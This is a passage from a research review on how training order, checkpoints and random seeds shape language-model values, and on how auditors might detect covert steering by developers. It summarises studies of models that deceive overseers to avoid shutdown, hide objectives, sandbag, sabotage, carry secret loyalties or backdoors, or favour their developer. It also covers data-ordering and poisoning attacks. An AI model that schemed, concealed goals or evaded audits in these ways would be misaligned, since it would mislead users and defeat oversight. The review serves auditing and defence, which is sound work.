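| Cheapest crew | All ambiguous | 92% |
| Cheapest crew | 2% favor the charter | 46% |

These figures are for GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, after 190 million tokens of midtraining. It took only 164 opposing examples to reverse the model's preference for the charter. The model described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking about its principles would not have revealed the change.

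Midtraining raised compliance with charter rules that the final examples never demonstrated, from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. In another model, midtraining raised charter-following by 34 points when the final stage was SFT, but by only 8 when it was GRPO without written reasoning. Most of these results come from a single seed, although a drop from 90% to 13% is unlikely to be due to chance.

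The starting checkpoint therefore had the most influence on questions that later training did not settle. This resembles the earlier findings on SFT, where models' stances lasted mainly because standard preference data contained little that opposed them. Evidence from large developers is mixed. According to Baines and colleagues, Anthropic researchers found that the benefits of midtraining can last through reinforcement learning, while OpenAI researchers found that they tend to disappear when a model learns to reason.

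Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found a more lasting effect in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, and for one model they made about 1% of the training text synthetic documents about AIs that behave well in high-stakes situations. Both models then went through the same SFT and DPO. Each test scenario offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving overseers to avoid shutdown. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the extra documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without them.

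The timing of the documents made little difference. In a separate comparison after post-training, the rate was 13.2% when the documents had appeared throughout pretraining and 15.2% when the model saw only 500 million tokens of them at the very end, about 0.09% of all the training text. At roughly that share, Lu and colleagues found clear protection after 49 billion tokens of pretraining but an uncertain result after 504 billion. One likely reason so little text was enough here is that the documents described situations much like those in the test, while the later safety training again did little to address the tested behavior, focusing instead on other risks such as dangerous instructions and toxic language.

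A checkpoint's behavior before post-training did not always predict its behavior afterward. Documents about badly behaved AIs raised the misaligned rate from 45% to 51% before post-training. Yet after post-training, the model that had seen them throughout pretraining was less misaligned than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behavior easier for later training to target. They had the resources to train only one seed per model.

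### The base model or the feedback

Murthy and colleagues used their model of polite speech to compare the influence of the starting model with that of the feedback data. They trained both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, with either DPO or PPO, giving eight combinations. Each run began with SFT on the preferred responses. At regular points during the preference stage, they measured the weights on informing the listener, being kind and managing appearances.

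The starting model mattered more than the feedback. Qwen gave more weight to informing the listener, and Llama gave more to how the speaker comes across, regardless of the data and method. As expected, UltraFeedback increased both models' weight on information, and HH-RLHF increased their weight on kindness, but the two models did not converge. Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training.

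The results on one measure partly contradict this. It describes how the speaker wants to appear to balance informing and kindness, where 1 means only informing. Under DPO, Qwen went to almost 1 while Llama stayed more balanced. Under PPO, all four combinations ended near 0.7, so the starting model's influence depended on the training method.

The comparison also can't isolate the effect of pretraining, because both starting models had already been through their developers' own post-training and differed in architecture and data. Feedback training made only one pass through each data set, which may not have been enough to overcome these differences.

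The base model can also affect the reward model built on it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama favored different values from those built on Google's Gemma. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models from both base models with the same source and amount of preference data. A developer who uses the same preference data but changes the reward model's base model may therefore change what training rewards.

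### What chance contributes

The same recipe can produce different checkpoints. In 2019, Tom McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT on the same data, changing only the random seed. The copies had almost the same test accuracy but generalized very differently to unfamiliar kinds of sentence. The following year, Jonathan Frankle and colleagues reported that networks which share the early part of training tend to reach the same region of the loss landscape (the loss as a function of all the parameters). Together, these findings suggested that chance matters most before two runs have shared much training.

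In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in safety training. They used 1-billion-parameter base models from three pretraining runs on each of 25 data sets, and gave every base model the same safety training with two seeds. They then measured how often each of the 150 models failed to refuse each of 3,212 prompts that disguise a harmful request.

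| What two models share | Correlation of their failures across prompts |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, in different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Which prompts a model failed on depended much more on its particular pretraining run than on its data set. The pattern of failures was distinctive enough to match all 75 pretraining runs to the right models after new safety training. The overall failure rate, however, depended most on the data set, which accounted for 49% of the variation. The pretraining run accounted for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%.

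The random seed explained little of the difference between runs. Chang and colleagues repeated one run twice with its original seed, so the initial parameters and the order of the data were identical. Only the hardware, the software and tiny variations in how graphics processors calculate could differ, yet the correlation was only 0.844. It was 0.822 when runs shared only the initial parameters or only the data order, and 0.823 when they shared neither. Saving the seed is therefore not enough to recreate a checkpoint.

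Comparing pretraining recipes using one model each ranked two data sets in the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of all six models for each data set. The standard error of a single model was 3.4 percentage points, about as large as the typical difference between data sets. Tice and colleagues found a much larger difference of 25 points, although on a different test. Lu and colleagues' gap of 8.2 points is closer to the standard error, but their branches shared 49 billion tokens of training and so probably varied less.

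Random variation during post-training can also be large compared with the effects under study. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models several times on the same harmless data. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.73 for harmfulness with one seed and 0.82 with another. When Han trained the Korean model to write in a short, plain style, stereotyped answers rose by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 points with three seeds, so the spread was larger than the smallest effect. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on political answers, results varied less between seeds with DPO than with SFT on all three models.

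### Order within pretraining

Larger models may be less sensitive to the random seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured the KL divergence between models that differed only in their seed. The models first became more alike, then sharply less so. Larger models slowly converged again late in training, while smaller ones never did.

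The order of pretraining data shows a similar trend. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining: An Analysis of Learning Dynamics*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models on the same 300 billion tokens, either in random order or sorted by how early people learn the words, how common the words are, or how varied the verbs are.

In models with up to 160 million parameters, random order made the final layer less stable late in training, which the fixed orders avoided. Order also affected a few skills. Sorting by verb variety improved accuracy on one kind of question by about 9 points on average, while sorting by word frequency reduced accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14. At 410 million parameters, the gain from verb variety had disappeared and the differences in stability were minimal. Elgaar and Amiri also trained 1-billion-parameter models, but only in random order and by verb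 variety. They report smaller differences than in the small models, but do not say that the differences vanished.

Sorting the text also changed when in training the models saw code, medical abstracts and web pages, so the effects may not come from the words or verbs themselves. Elgaar and Amiri link the instability to the limited capacity of small models, whose final layer can represent only so many patterns. Extra capacity could solve that problem by letting a model store more facts and grammar, but order effects between values could remain, because a larger model still can't both answer and refuse the same request.

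## Could a developer steer values through training order without being noticed?

A developer who knows that training order affects a model's values could use covert steering, which means deliberately choosing the order, schedule or starting checkpoint to shift those values without disclosing it.

Other undisclosed choices can look like covert steering from outside. A developer might train helpfulness last to save computing time, say nothing about it, and end up with a less cautious model. Another might inherit its training order from an older recipe and never learn that the order affects values. Both could take the same training steps and release the same model as a developer who steers covertly, and differ only in their reasons. A choice can also become covert steering later, if a developer picks an order for speed, notices that it makes the model more favorable toward the company's products,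 and quietly keeps it for that reason.

Covert steering can work only if the training order changes the model by more than the retraining floor, the developer knows the direction of that change, and outsiders can't see what the developer did.

### Attacks that use only order

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, were the first to show that someone can change what a model learns by reordering its data, without altering any example or label. In their setup, the attacker has broken into the system that delivers data to the model. They tested the attack on image classifiers using two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and on a small text classifier using AGNews, a set of news articles sorted by topic.

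The table shows accuracy on test data, with ranges covering four hostile training orders. A batch is the group of examples used in one training step.

| Data | Normal training | Same batches, reordered | New batches on each pass, reordered | Examples regrouped into different batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 89.4–90.3% | 26.1–31.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 72.4–74.9% | 18.0–31.4% |
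| AGNews | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 90.1–91.0% | 56.5–89.2% |

Reordering whole batches seriously damaged the image models but had almost no effect on the text model. Even the image models lost at most about 3 points when training formed new batches on each pass through the data. Regrouping the examples was far more harmful and also hurt the text model, although the text results also varied a lot by chance.

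Lowering accuracy doesn't help a developer who wants a good model with different values, so another of the experiments is more relevant. Shumailov and colleagues planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior triggered by a particular pattern in the input. With full access to the model, the attacker made it give a chosen wrong label to 91% of images carrying the pattern, compared with over 99% when the attacker tampered with the training images. But the 91% result doesn't come from order alone, because the attacker also chose which genuine examples the model saw and how often.

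The closest precedent for steering a value involves fairness. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on tasks such as predicting income and measured how much their error rates differed between men and women. This gap varied widely when they changed only the order of the data, and much less when they changed only the initial parameters. They then designed orders for a single pass through the data that could control the gap with little effect on overall accuracy, even when training included a method for reducing bias. A developer steering covertly would likewise want to shift a measure of values without changing the usual score. However, these networks were small, with only one hidden layer of 64 units.

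Later results on order are mixed. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, trained a two-layer transformer on arithmetic that wraps around at 9,973, as hours wrap around at 12. Two fixed orders led to 99.5% accuracy on new problems within 700 passes through the data. With the same examples reshuffled on every pass, accuracy was 0.3% after 5,000 passes. LeDoux notes that any fixed order happens to contain patterns that help with the task in this kind of arithmetic, which isn't true in general. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, reordered 100 of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and accuracy fell from 95.9% to 95.0%. They did this in a single run, so the drop could be due to chance.

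Some evidence comes from a larger language model, though it involves altered data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the position of harmful examples during fine-tuning affected whether an attack on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded. The attack worked best when these examples were spread evenly through the data, so ordinary shuffling would have helped the attacker more than careful placement. None of these experiments used order alone to shift a chosen value in a large language model.

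One defense is to prevent the trainer from choosing the order of the data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) derives the order from a random seed tied to the data set. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) takes the seed from the latest block of a blockchain, so the trainer can't know it in advance. These methods fix the order of examples within a data set. When a model trains on several data sets in turn, the first method makes a new seed for each one but doesn't control the order of the data sets themselves.

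### Is the effect larger than chance?

Liu and colleagues' Llama experiments with DPO and GRPO showed that swapping whole training stages can change a model by more than the variation between repeated runs of the same training. The evidence is much weaker for helpfulness and harmlessness, because Bhandari and colleagues found small gaps between the two orders and used a single seed.

The order of whole stages is also hard to hide, since a technical report that describes the stages will normally reveal it. A developer who wanted secrecy would do better to reorder examples within a stage. Chen (2026), in *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*, tested both kinds of change on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The training problems came in two versions, with answers that followed incompatible conventions, both correct. Chen measured the share of the model's answers that followed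 one of the conventions.

When the model trained on all of one version and then all of the other, the share was 0.87. Nine ways of mixing or alternating the two versions gave shares between 0.41 and 0.49. With three seeds per arrangement, the differences among these nine were too small to distinguish from chance.

The learning rate explains much of this. In those runs it fell towards zero by the end of training, as is common. When Chen kept it constant, eight of the mixed and alternating arrangements spread over a range of 0.22, up from 0.04. The last steps are the most likely to affect the final model because no later steps can undo them, and a falling learning rate makes them tiny. In the earlier example with one parameter and two targets, shrinking the alternating steps from 0.1 to 0.01 over a long run would cut the last objective's advantage from about 0.05 to about 0.005.

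In this experiment, an ordinary description of training would reveal the order that had a large effect, while the orders that are easy to hide had very little effect under a normal learning rate. A developer would therefore have to trade influence over the model's values against secrecy. Chen's results on a second Qwen model only partly matched these findings, so the trade-off may not hold everywhere.

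### Can the developer tell which way the values will move?

Tests of Sweeney's Lie-bracket method showed that theory gives reliable predictions only over short stretches of training. Before running the experiments, Chen registered three explanations of how training order would act, and the results contradicted all three.

Predictions about the effects of training order can be quite detailed over short stretches of training. Before training in either order, Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, estimated which words the order of two data sources would affect. In tests on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, giving less weight to the ten words or word fragments with the largest predicted effect closed a median of 32% of the gap between the orders. Adjusting equally common words or fragments with almost no predicted effect closed almost none of it. These tests used at most eight plain gradient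 steps per source, far fewer than a real training stage.

A developer can do this without a theory, by training the model in both orders, testing the values of each version and releasing the one they prefer. This is affordable for a company that already repeats its post-training stages to tune other settings, as the Olmo 3 team did. Testing the two orders on a different model would be less reliable, because the better order can differ between models, as it did for OLMo and Qwen in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

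A developer could select among random seeds in the same way. In Chang and colleagues' jailbreak experiments, the post-training seed controlled only the order of the examples. Models that differed only in this seed failed on nearly the same prompts, but only 67% of pairs shared the same most effective template out of 91 jailbreak templates. If a refusal rate varies across retraining runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten runs would be about 3 points above the average. That gain is too small to meet the requirement of exceeding the retraining floor, but the developer could very easily deny having selected the model, because chance could have produced it.

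### Would anyone notice?

Outsiders might notice a model's values without noticing how the developer produced them. For example, anyone who tests a model can see whether it refuses fewer requests than its competitors, but the test results won't show that the developer tried two training orders and kept the more permissive model.

Some tests would also miss the change in behavior. Across twelve arrangements of the data, Chen found that the share of answers following one convention ranged from 0.04 to 0.87, while total accuracy under the two conventions stayed within about 10%. A benchmark that accepted either convention would have shown little difference between models that favored opposite conventions. Similarly, a general test of ability could miss a difference in values between two equally capable models.

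Steering values by choosing the starting checkpoint could be even harder to detect, because two checkpoints with similar refusal rates can diverge once the next stage of training begins. An outsider who tested both before that stage would have no reason to object to either.

Checking the training data wouldn't help either because, as LeDoux points out, every example can be legitimate and the overall mixture unchanged. LeDoux also measured how much of the training signal depended on order and got about 85% for helpful, harmful and random orders alike, so a large value isn't a sign of manipulation. LeDoux is more worried about accidental effects than deliberate manipulation. If one AI model arranges the training data for another and earns rewards for the second model's progress, it could settle on influential orders without anyone intending it. A developer who noticed this and kept quiet could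 turn it into covert steering.

### Simpler ways to steer

Order is only one of several ways for a developer to shift a model's values, and most of the others are easier to control.

| Method | What the developer changes | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which examples the model learns from | The examples |
| Reward weights | How much each objective counts | The training settings |
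| Written principles | Documents describing how the model should behave | The documents |
| System prompt | Instructions added to each conversation | The text of the prompt |
| Order, schedule or checkpoint | When the model sees the same material, or where a stage starts | The training log, or a rerun in another order |

Changing the data shifts a model's values much more than changing the order does. Liu and colleagues varied the mix of opinions in SFT and produced Llama models that agreed with Democrats on anywhere from 0% to 99% of the questions where the models sided with either party. The midtraining experiments of Baines and colleagues showed that very little data can be enough.

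Training data can also carry a hidden preference. Liu and colleagues found that models with a political leaning passed it on to other models trained on their answers to ordinary tasks, even though the training data contained no explicit opinion questions. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) studies models trained to favor a particular person or organization when a private condition is met. As the title indicates, audits that can only question the model may miss the loyalty.

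A system prompt is easier to use than any of these, because the developer can change it in minutes without retraining. But the developer has to write the instruction down, and an instruction to favor the company would be hard to explain away if it leaked.

Steering values through training order is easier to deny than steering them through the choice of data or objectives. A developer could publish an accurate list of every data set and objective and still leave out the order that shaped the model's values. If someone asked about the order, the developer could usually give an innocent explanation, such as lower cost or less overfitting, and it might be partly true.

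Training order is most useful to a dishonest developer when auditors check the data and objectives but not the sequence. If outsiders can't inspect the data, the developer can steer more strongly by changing it and has little reason to bother with order. Outsiders who can inspect the full training log and rerun the stages can see the order and measure its effect. Stricter audits of the data alone could therefore make manipulating the order more attractive.

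### The developer as agenda setter

A committee chair who sets the order of votes can use it to control the result only if the chair knows what the voters prefer and no option beats all the others.

A developer fully controls the training order, while a chair may be bound by parliamentary rules or face objections from members. Users normally have no say in that order and may never learn what it was.

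Knowing how each stage will change the model is the developer's equivalent of knowing the voters. The developer knows less than the chair in the three-voter example, who can work out the winner of every agenda in advance. But the developer can run the whole training sequence in private, look at the result and start again, while the chair can hold the vote only once. These retries make up for much of the missing knowledge, though they require extra computing.

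The requirement that no option beats all the others applies loosely to training too. If one way of responding does best on every objective, a developer can't use order to justify a different balance, and training on the objectives together for long enough should find that response whatever the order. Instruction following and honesty in UltraFeedback come close to this case. A developer has more room to steer on requests where a helpful answer conflicts with a cautious one.

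Even then, a developer has less power than an agenda setter has in McKelvey's theorem, because small training steps towards fixed targets tend to leave the model somewhere between those targets. A developer could probably make a model more or less cautious by changing the training order, within the range its objectives already allow. They would need different data or a different objective to give it a loyalty that none of the existing objectives rewards.

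### Known cases

We found no documented case of a developer covertly steering a model's values through training order. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a successful case would leave little public trace.

The nearest example was done openly. Lou and colleagues put harmlessness last to limit it and said so in their paper, so anyone can read their reason and disagree with it.

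*Value Leakage* (2026) reports that every frontier model it tested sometimes gave answers influenced by its own values without disclosing this to the user. In some cases, Anthropic's Claude models gave answers biased in favor of Anthropic. The paper tested finished models, so its results can't show whether anyone intended the bias or which part of training produced it.

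## What can tests on a finished model reveal about its training order?

If a developer releases a model and says that harmlessness training came last, an outsider might want to check whether that is true, whether the order changed the model's values, and whether the developer chose the order for that effect. Each question needs its own evidence. For example, signs that a model was trained on safety data late in the process don't show that training on it earlier would have changed any of the model's answers.

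### Recent training leaves a mark on activations

As a network processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. *Fresh in Memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) found that these numbers depend partly on how recently the model trained on related material.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on facts about 16,000 famous people, replacing each name with a random string so that the model couldn't use what it already knew. They split the people into six groups and trained the model on one group after another, with five passes through each group's data. They then asked the model about the invented names, using wording that hadn't appeared in training, and averaged the activations for each group. In a suitable two-dimensional projection, the six averages lay roughly on a straight line, in the order of training.

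They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take activations as input. A probe distinguished the first group from the last with over 90% accuracy on names held out from the probe's training, compared with 50% for guessing. Neighboring stages were harder to separate. When the model had trained only on a mixture of all six groups, probes did no better than guessing. The result also held for small Qwen models and, at about 85% accuracy, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

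To train the probe, an auditor would need access to the activations and some material whose place in training is already known. Even then, the probe could give the wrong order. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues retrained the model on one of the earlier groups, that group moved to the "most recent" end of the line, and the groups that had followed it sometimes swapped places. Training on a group for 15 passes instead of five also made it look more recent, so a long early stage could resemble a late one.

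Further training on a mixture of the six groups also weakens the signal. After 30 passes, accuracy fell to about 63%, which is still better than guessing. Mixing the data at the end would therefore not fully hide the earlier order, but an auditor could draw only weak conclusions from the remaining signal.

A bigger problem for auditing values is that the six groups contained the same kinds of facts, while real training stages differ in content. A probe that separates safety prompts from coding prompts may be detecting only their topic, not which the model was trained on first.

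### Checking a claimed order against what the model remembers

Language models retain later training examples better than earlier ones. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) compare this to a palimpsest, a manuscript that someone has erased and written over, with traces of the old text still visible. They designed a test based on this pattern to help developers prove that someone else's product was built on their model, but it can also check a claim about data order.

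The tester takes a random sample of training examples and records each one's position in the claimed order and the log-probability the model under test assigns to it. Some texts are easier to predict than others, so the tester subtracts the log-probability that an unrelated reference model assigns to the same example. The test statistic is the rank correlation between these differences and the positions. If the developer shuffled the data at random and the model under test is independent of that shuffle, the expected correlation is zero.

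This makes the false alarm rate exact. A tester who sets the threshold at 1% will wrongly flag 1% of unrelated models, whatever the data contain. The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. A correlation of 0.01 could easily arise by chance over 10,000 examples, but over 250,000 examples, chance would produce one that large only about three times in ten million.

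Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 public models that others had fine-tuned from the open Pythia and OLMo families. The p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this strong arising by chance, was around one in 100 million or lower for all but six. The three weakest results among the Pythia models came from small models whose fine-tuning had badly damaged their ability to predict ordinary text. The test used about 100,000 tokens for each Pythia model and 5 million for each OLMo model. It can also work, though less efficiently, when the tester sees only the model's predicted tokens and not their probabilities.

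The test also revealed an apparent error in the documentation for one Pythia model. According to the documentation, the model trained on a version of the data set with duplicates removed, but the results strongly suggest (p = 10⁻⁶⁰) that it trained on the version with duplicates. An auditor could use the same test to catch a false training log.

But all these results concern the order of examples within pretraining, and the guarantee depends on random shuffling. Developers don't shuffle the order of whole stages. If harmlessness came last and the model finds harmlessness examples easy to predict, that could be because they came last or because short refusals are always easy to predict. A developer could fix this by randomly assigning neutral examples, such as facts about invented people, to stages before training begins. Their position would then be independent of their content, so the exact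 test would apply to them.

A failed test is harder to interpret, because the claimed order may be false, the tester may have used too few examples, or later training may have erased the traces. The traces can last a long time, though. In one OLMo model, a test could still detect the order of the first pass through the data after another 544 billion tokens of training (p < 10⁻¹⁰), but it required 64 million tokens.

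### Telling models apart by what they write

An outsider who can't see a model's training data or probabilities can still study its output. Suzuki, Ri and Takase tested whether models trained on identical data write distinguishably different text in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025). They trained 1-billion-parameter models on the same 100 billion tokens and had each one continue the openings of up to a million web pages. They then trained a classifier to identify which of three models had written a given text, a task where random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

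The classifier was right 46.1% of the time when the models differed in both initial weights and data order, and 39.9% of the time when only the initial weights differed. In a separate test, Suzuki and colleagues fine-tuned one pretrained model on the Alpaca instructions in three orders, and the classifier identified the source of 40.3% of texts. So the order of examples alone leaves a detectable difference, even in a single pass of fine-tuning.

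The difference is slight, and a simpler classifier that only counted word fragments did almost as well, at 39.9%. The models apparently differed mainly in how often they used particular words. Suzuki and colleagues think such differences are unlikely to matter much in practice. The models also became harder to tell apart in longer pretraining runs, of up to a trillion tokens.

These fingerprints identify a particular model, not its training order. With one model per order, the classifier could be picking up any accident of that run. To find out whether harmlessness was trained last, an auditor would have to train several models in each order, train a classifier to separate the two groups, and check that it also works on new runs. These experiments don't show that a classifier could do this. Once the auditor had trained all those models, comparing their values directly would be more useful.

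### Estimating what another order would have produced

Once an auditor knows the training order, finding out whether it mattered requires a comparison with a model trained in another order, which usually doesn't exist. *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate the effect of training order without retraining.

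The model first trains once in an ordinary order, and the developer saves its parameters θ_t after every batch t. For each saved checkpoint and each batch, the method computes the step Γ that the Adam optimizer would take, and Γ′, the rate at which that step changes as the parameters change. It then follows a new order one batch at a time:

γ_{t+1} ≈ γ_t − η [ Γ(θ_t, B) + (γ_t − θ_t) · Γ′(θ_t, B) ]

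Here γ_t is the parameter estimate under the new order, B is the next batch in that order, and η is the step size. The correction inside the brackets accounts for the gap between the estimated and saved models. A more elaborate version adds a second-order term.

Yang and colleagues tested this on a 636-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles, which they divided into between 8 and 256 batches. For each number of batches, they trained the model in ten random orders and compared its actual perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with the estimates. Their baseline was a random number between the best and worst actual results. The better version of the method had 41% to 71% of the baseline's error. But the more elaborate version was worse than the simple one with 16 and 256 batches, and an auditor wouldn't know in advance which to trust.

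The method saves the most time when comparing hundreds of orders, where it was up to 133 times faster per order than retraining. An auditor usually cares about only two or three orders of whole stages, so retraining may take little longer and would give an actual result rather than an estimate. The method also assumes that the batches stay the same when their order changes, which isn't true of GRPO, where the model trains on responses it writes itself. Nobody has shown that an estimate accurate enough for perplexity is also accurate enough for a refusal rate.

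It would take less compute to predict the effect of order from how each data source affects the model. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) tested the guess that a model does better on a task when the more helpful of two sources comes last. The paper recorded predictions for the size and direction of each effect, then trained 99 models, including 30 in each order of the paired sources. The predictions did not hold in general. With three seeds per order, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about two percentage points or more, and the paper calls the inconclusive results "unresolved" instead of counting them as evidence that order has no effect.

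### Further training as a probe

Two models can behave alike and still respond differently to the same further training. An auditor can look for such differences by giving copies of both models the same extra training and comparing what each one loses. The test requires permission to fine-tune the models, through their weights or a fine-tuning service, but not access to the original training data.

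Comparisons of refusals should use the erosion that Lu and colleagues measured, because final refusal rates alone can be misleading. If one model falls from 95% to 80% and another from 82% to 78%, the first still refuses more requests, but it has lost 15 percentage points and the second only four.

The answer depends on which requests the auditor uses and how the auditor counts refusals. The safety text in that study did much more to preserve refusals on XSTest than on AdvBench. Lu and colleagues counted refusals by searching the first 300 characters of each reply for ten stock phrases, such as "I cannot". A model might open with such a phrase and then comply, so they also ran a separate classifier, which gave the same result as the phrase search for 97–99% of replies.

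The extra stage can also push against a particular value, as the 40 opposing examples did in the political experiments described earlier. An auditor could use a similarly small data set to look for a value that later training had hidden.

But a difference in erosion shows only that two models differ in some way that ordinary tests missed. The cause could be the order of the stages, the content of the data, the length of pretraining or chance. To attribute the difference to order, the auditor needs a comparison model that differs only in order. Further training can also change models that aren't concealing anything. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report on a UK AI Security Institute exercise in which further training was the best way to expose models that were concealing their abilities, but sometimes improved the scores of other models too.

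### An illustrative audit

Suppose a developer says it trained a model on harmlessness and then on helpfulness, and gives an auditor the data, the starting checkpoint and the settings. The auditor trains three models in that order and three in the reverse order, with different random seeds. The test set has 300 pairs of replies, 100 each on medicine, chemistry and politics. Each pair contains a cautious reply and a full one, and the auditor records the log-odds that each model assigns to the cautious reply.

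The absolute difference between two models trained in the same order averages 0.10, which is the retraining floor. For two models trained in different orders, it averages 0.18, or 1.8 times the floor.

The ratio suggests that changing the order moves the model more than changing the seed does. If the two sources of variation are independent, order alone accounts for about √(0.18² − 0.10²), or 0.15. A shift of that size would raise a reply's probability, relative to the other reply in the pair, from 50% to about 54%.

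With so few runs, the ratio could still be due to chance. Six models can be divided into two groups of three in ten ways. If order made no difference, each division would be equally likely to give the highest ratio, so the division by training order would do so one time in ten. With four models per order, that chance would fall to one in 35.

A ratio of 1.8 also does not show what changed, because both sets of results in the table would produce it. A positive shift means the models were more cautious when harmlessness came last.

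| Topic | Floor | Case 1: difference between orders | Case 1: average shift | Case 2: difference between orders | Case 2: average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.10 | 0.32 | +0.30 | 0.18 | +0.01 |
| Chemistry | 0.10 | 0.11 | +0.01 | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| Politics | 0.10 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.18 | +0.01 |

In the first case, order changed how cautious the model is about medicine and almost nothing else. In the second, it changed many individual answers in both directions without making the model more or less cautious on any topic. Only the first looks like a shift in values, and the signed averages for each topic are needed to tell the two cases apart. The shift of 0.30 should then be compared with its own floor, the average medical shift between models that differ only in seed, because a new seed might also move all the medical answers together.

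Signed tests also provide stronger evidence from a few runs. Suppose the auditor predicts before training that putting harmlessness last will make the model more cautious about medicine. With three models per order, all three harmlessness-last models would be more cautious than the other three by chance only one time in 20. With four models per order, the figure is one in 70. The prediction has to come first because an auditor who checks 40 topics at the usual 5% threshold should expect about two false alarms. Any topic that stands out unexpectedly therefore needs a second test on new models.

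The choice of floor can also mislead. The gap Han found between two orders of DPO stages was about seven times the variation from rerunning the earlier SFT stage. Rerunning a DPO stage produced more variation, which cut the ratio by more than half. An auditor should measure the floor by rerunning the stages whose order is in question.

So far the audit has tested only the recipe, and the developer could have released a model trained some other way, so the auditor should run the same test on the released model. In the first case, if the released model is about as cautious on medicine as the three models trained in the stated order, the developer's account is plausible. If it matches the other three, the stated order is probably wrong, or some other setting differed. In the second case, the medical scores of the two groups would overlap, so the test could not show which order was used.

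### Looking for a hidden objective

An auditor who can't retrain the model can still look for suspicious values without knowing where they came from. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested how well people do this. They trained a model to exploit flaws in how a reward model scores responses, and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

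People who know the answer can't attempt the puzzle again, so researchers have since replaced them with AI agents. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single agent solved it 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. In one run, the agent inspected the model's internal activity, guessed that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by asking it for travel advice about Switzerland. Tools for inspecting the network and searching the training data were key to success, which suggests that an outsider who can only chat with the model is at a serious disadvantage.

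Sheshadri and colleagues found a different pattern with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An agent that could only chat with the models identified the behavior in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which used a second model to write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that inspect the network helped less. The agent could submit ten guesses and needed only one to be right, so these rates overstate how often it would succeed with a single guess.

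Success also depended on how the model had learned the behavior. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behavior. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Neither group is much like a model whose values shifted because of training order. Sheshadri and colleagues note that deliberately planted behaviors may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely, and a small change in caution across many medical answers would be very diffuse.

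*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with models that did not try to hide. A researcher working with an automated agent correctly separated three sabotaging models from two benign ones within two hours. Working alone, the agent flagged only one of the three. It had found clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but averaging its scores over thousands of conversations obscured them. The researcher caught those two models by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

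Finding an unwanted value doesn't explain where it came from. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and secret loyalties, recommends testing models at every checkpoint during development as well as at the end. If the model's views on a topic changed sharply between two checkpoints, the auditor would at least know which stage to examine. Order might still not be the cause, because that stage could have had the same effect anywhere in the sequence. To find out, the auditor would have to train a model with the stages in another order, as in the illustrative audit.

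### What no test of the model can show

Even if the audit confirmed that helpfulness training came last and that this made the model less cautious about medicine, it wouldn't reveal the developer's intent. A developer who put helpfulness last only to save computing time would have produced the same weights.

If an auditor reruns the developer's recipe nine times and the released model is less cautious than all nine, the developer might have trained many versions and picked the most permissive. But an honestly chosen model would also be the least cautious of the ten one time in ten. Internal records would be much better evidence of intent, such as an email in which staff discuss how training order affects caution before choosing the order, or evaluation results for versions they decided not to release.

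## What records would an auditor need, and who must keep them?

The illustrative audit was possible only because the developer handed over the data, the starting checkpoint and the settings. A public description of the training recipe can't replace these records if it omits the training order.

### Two true descriptions of different models

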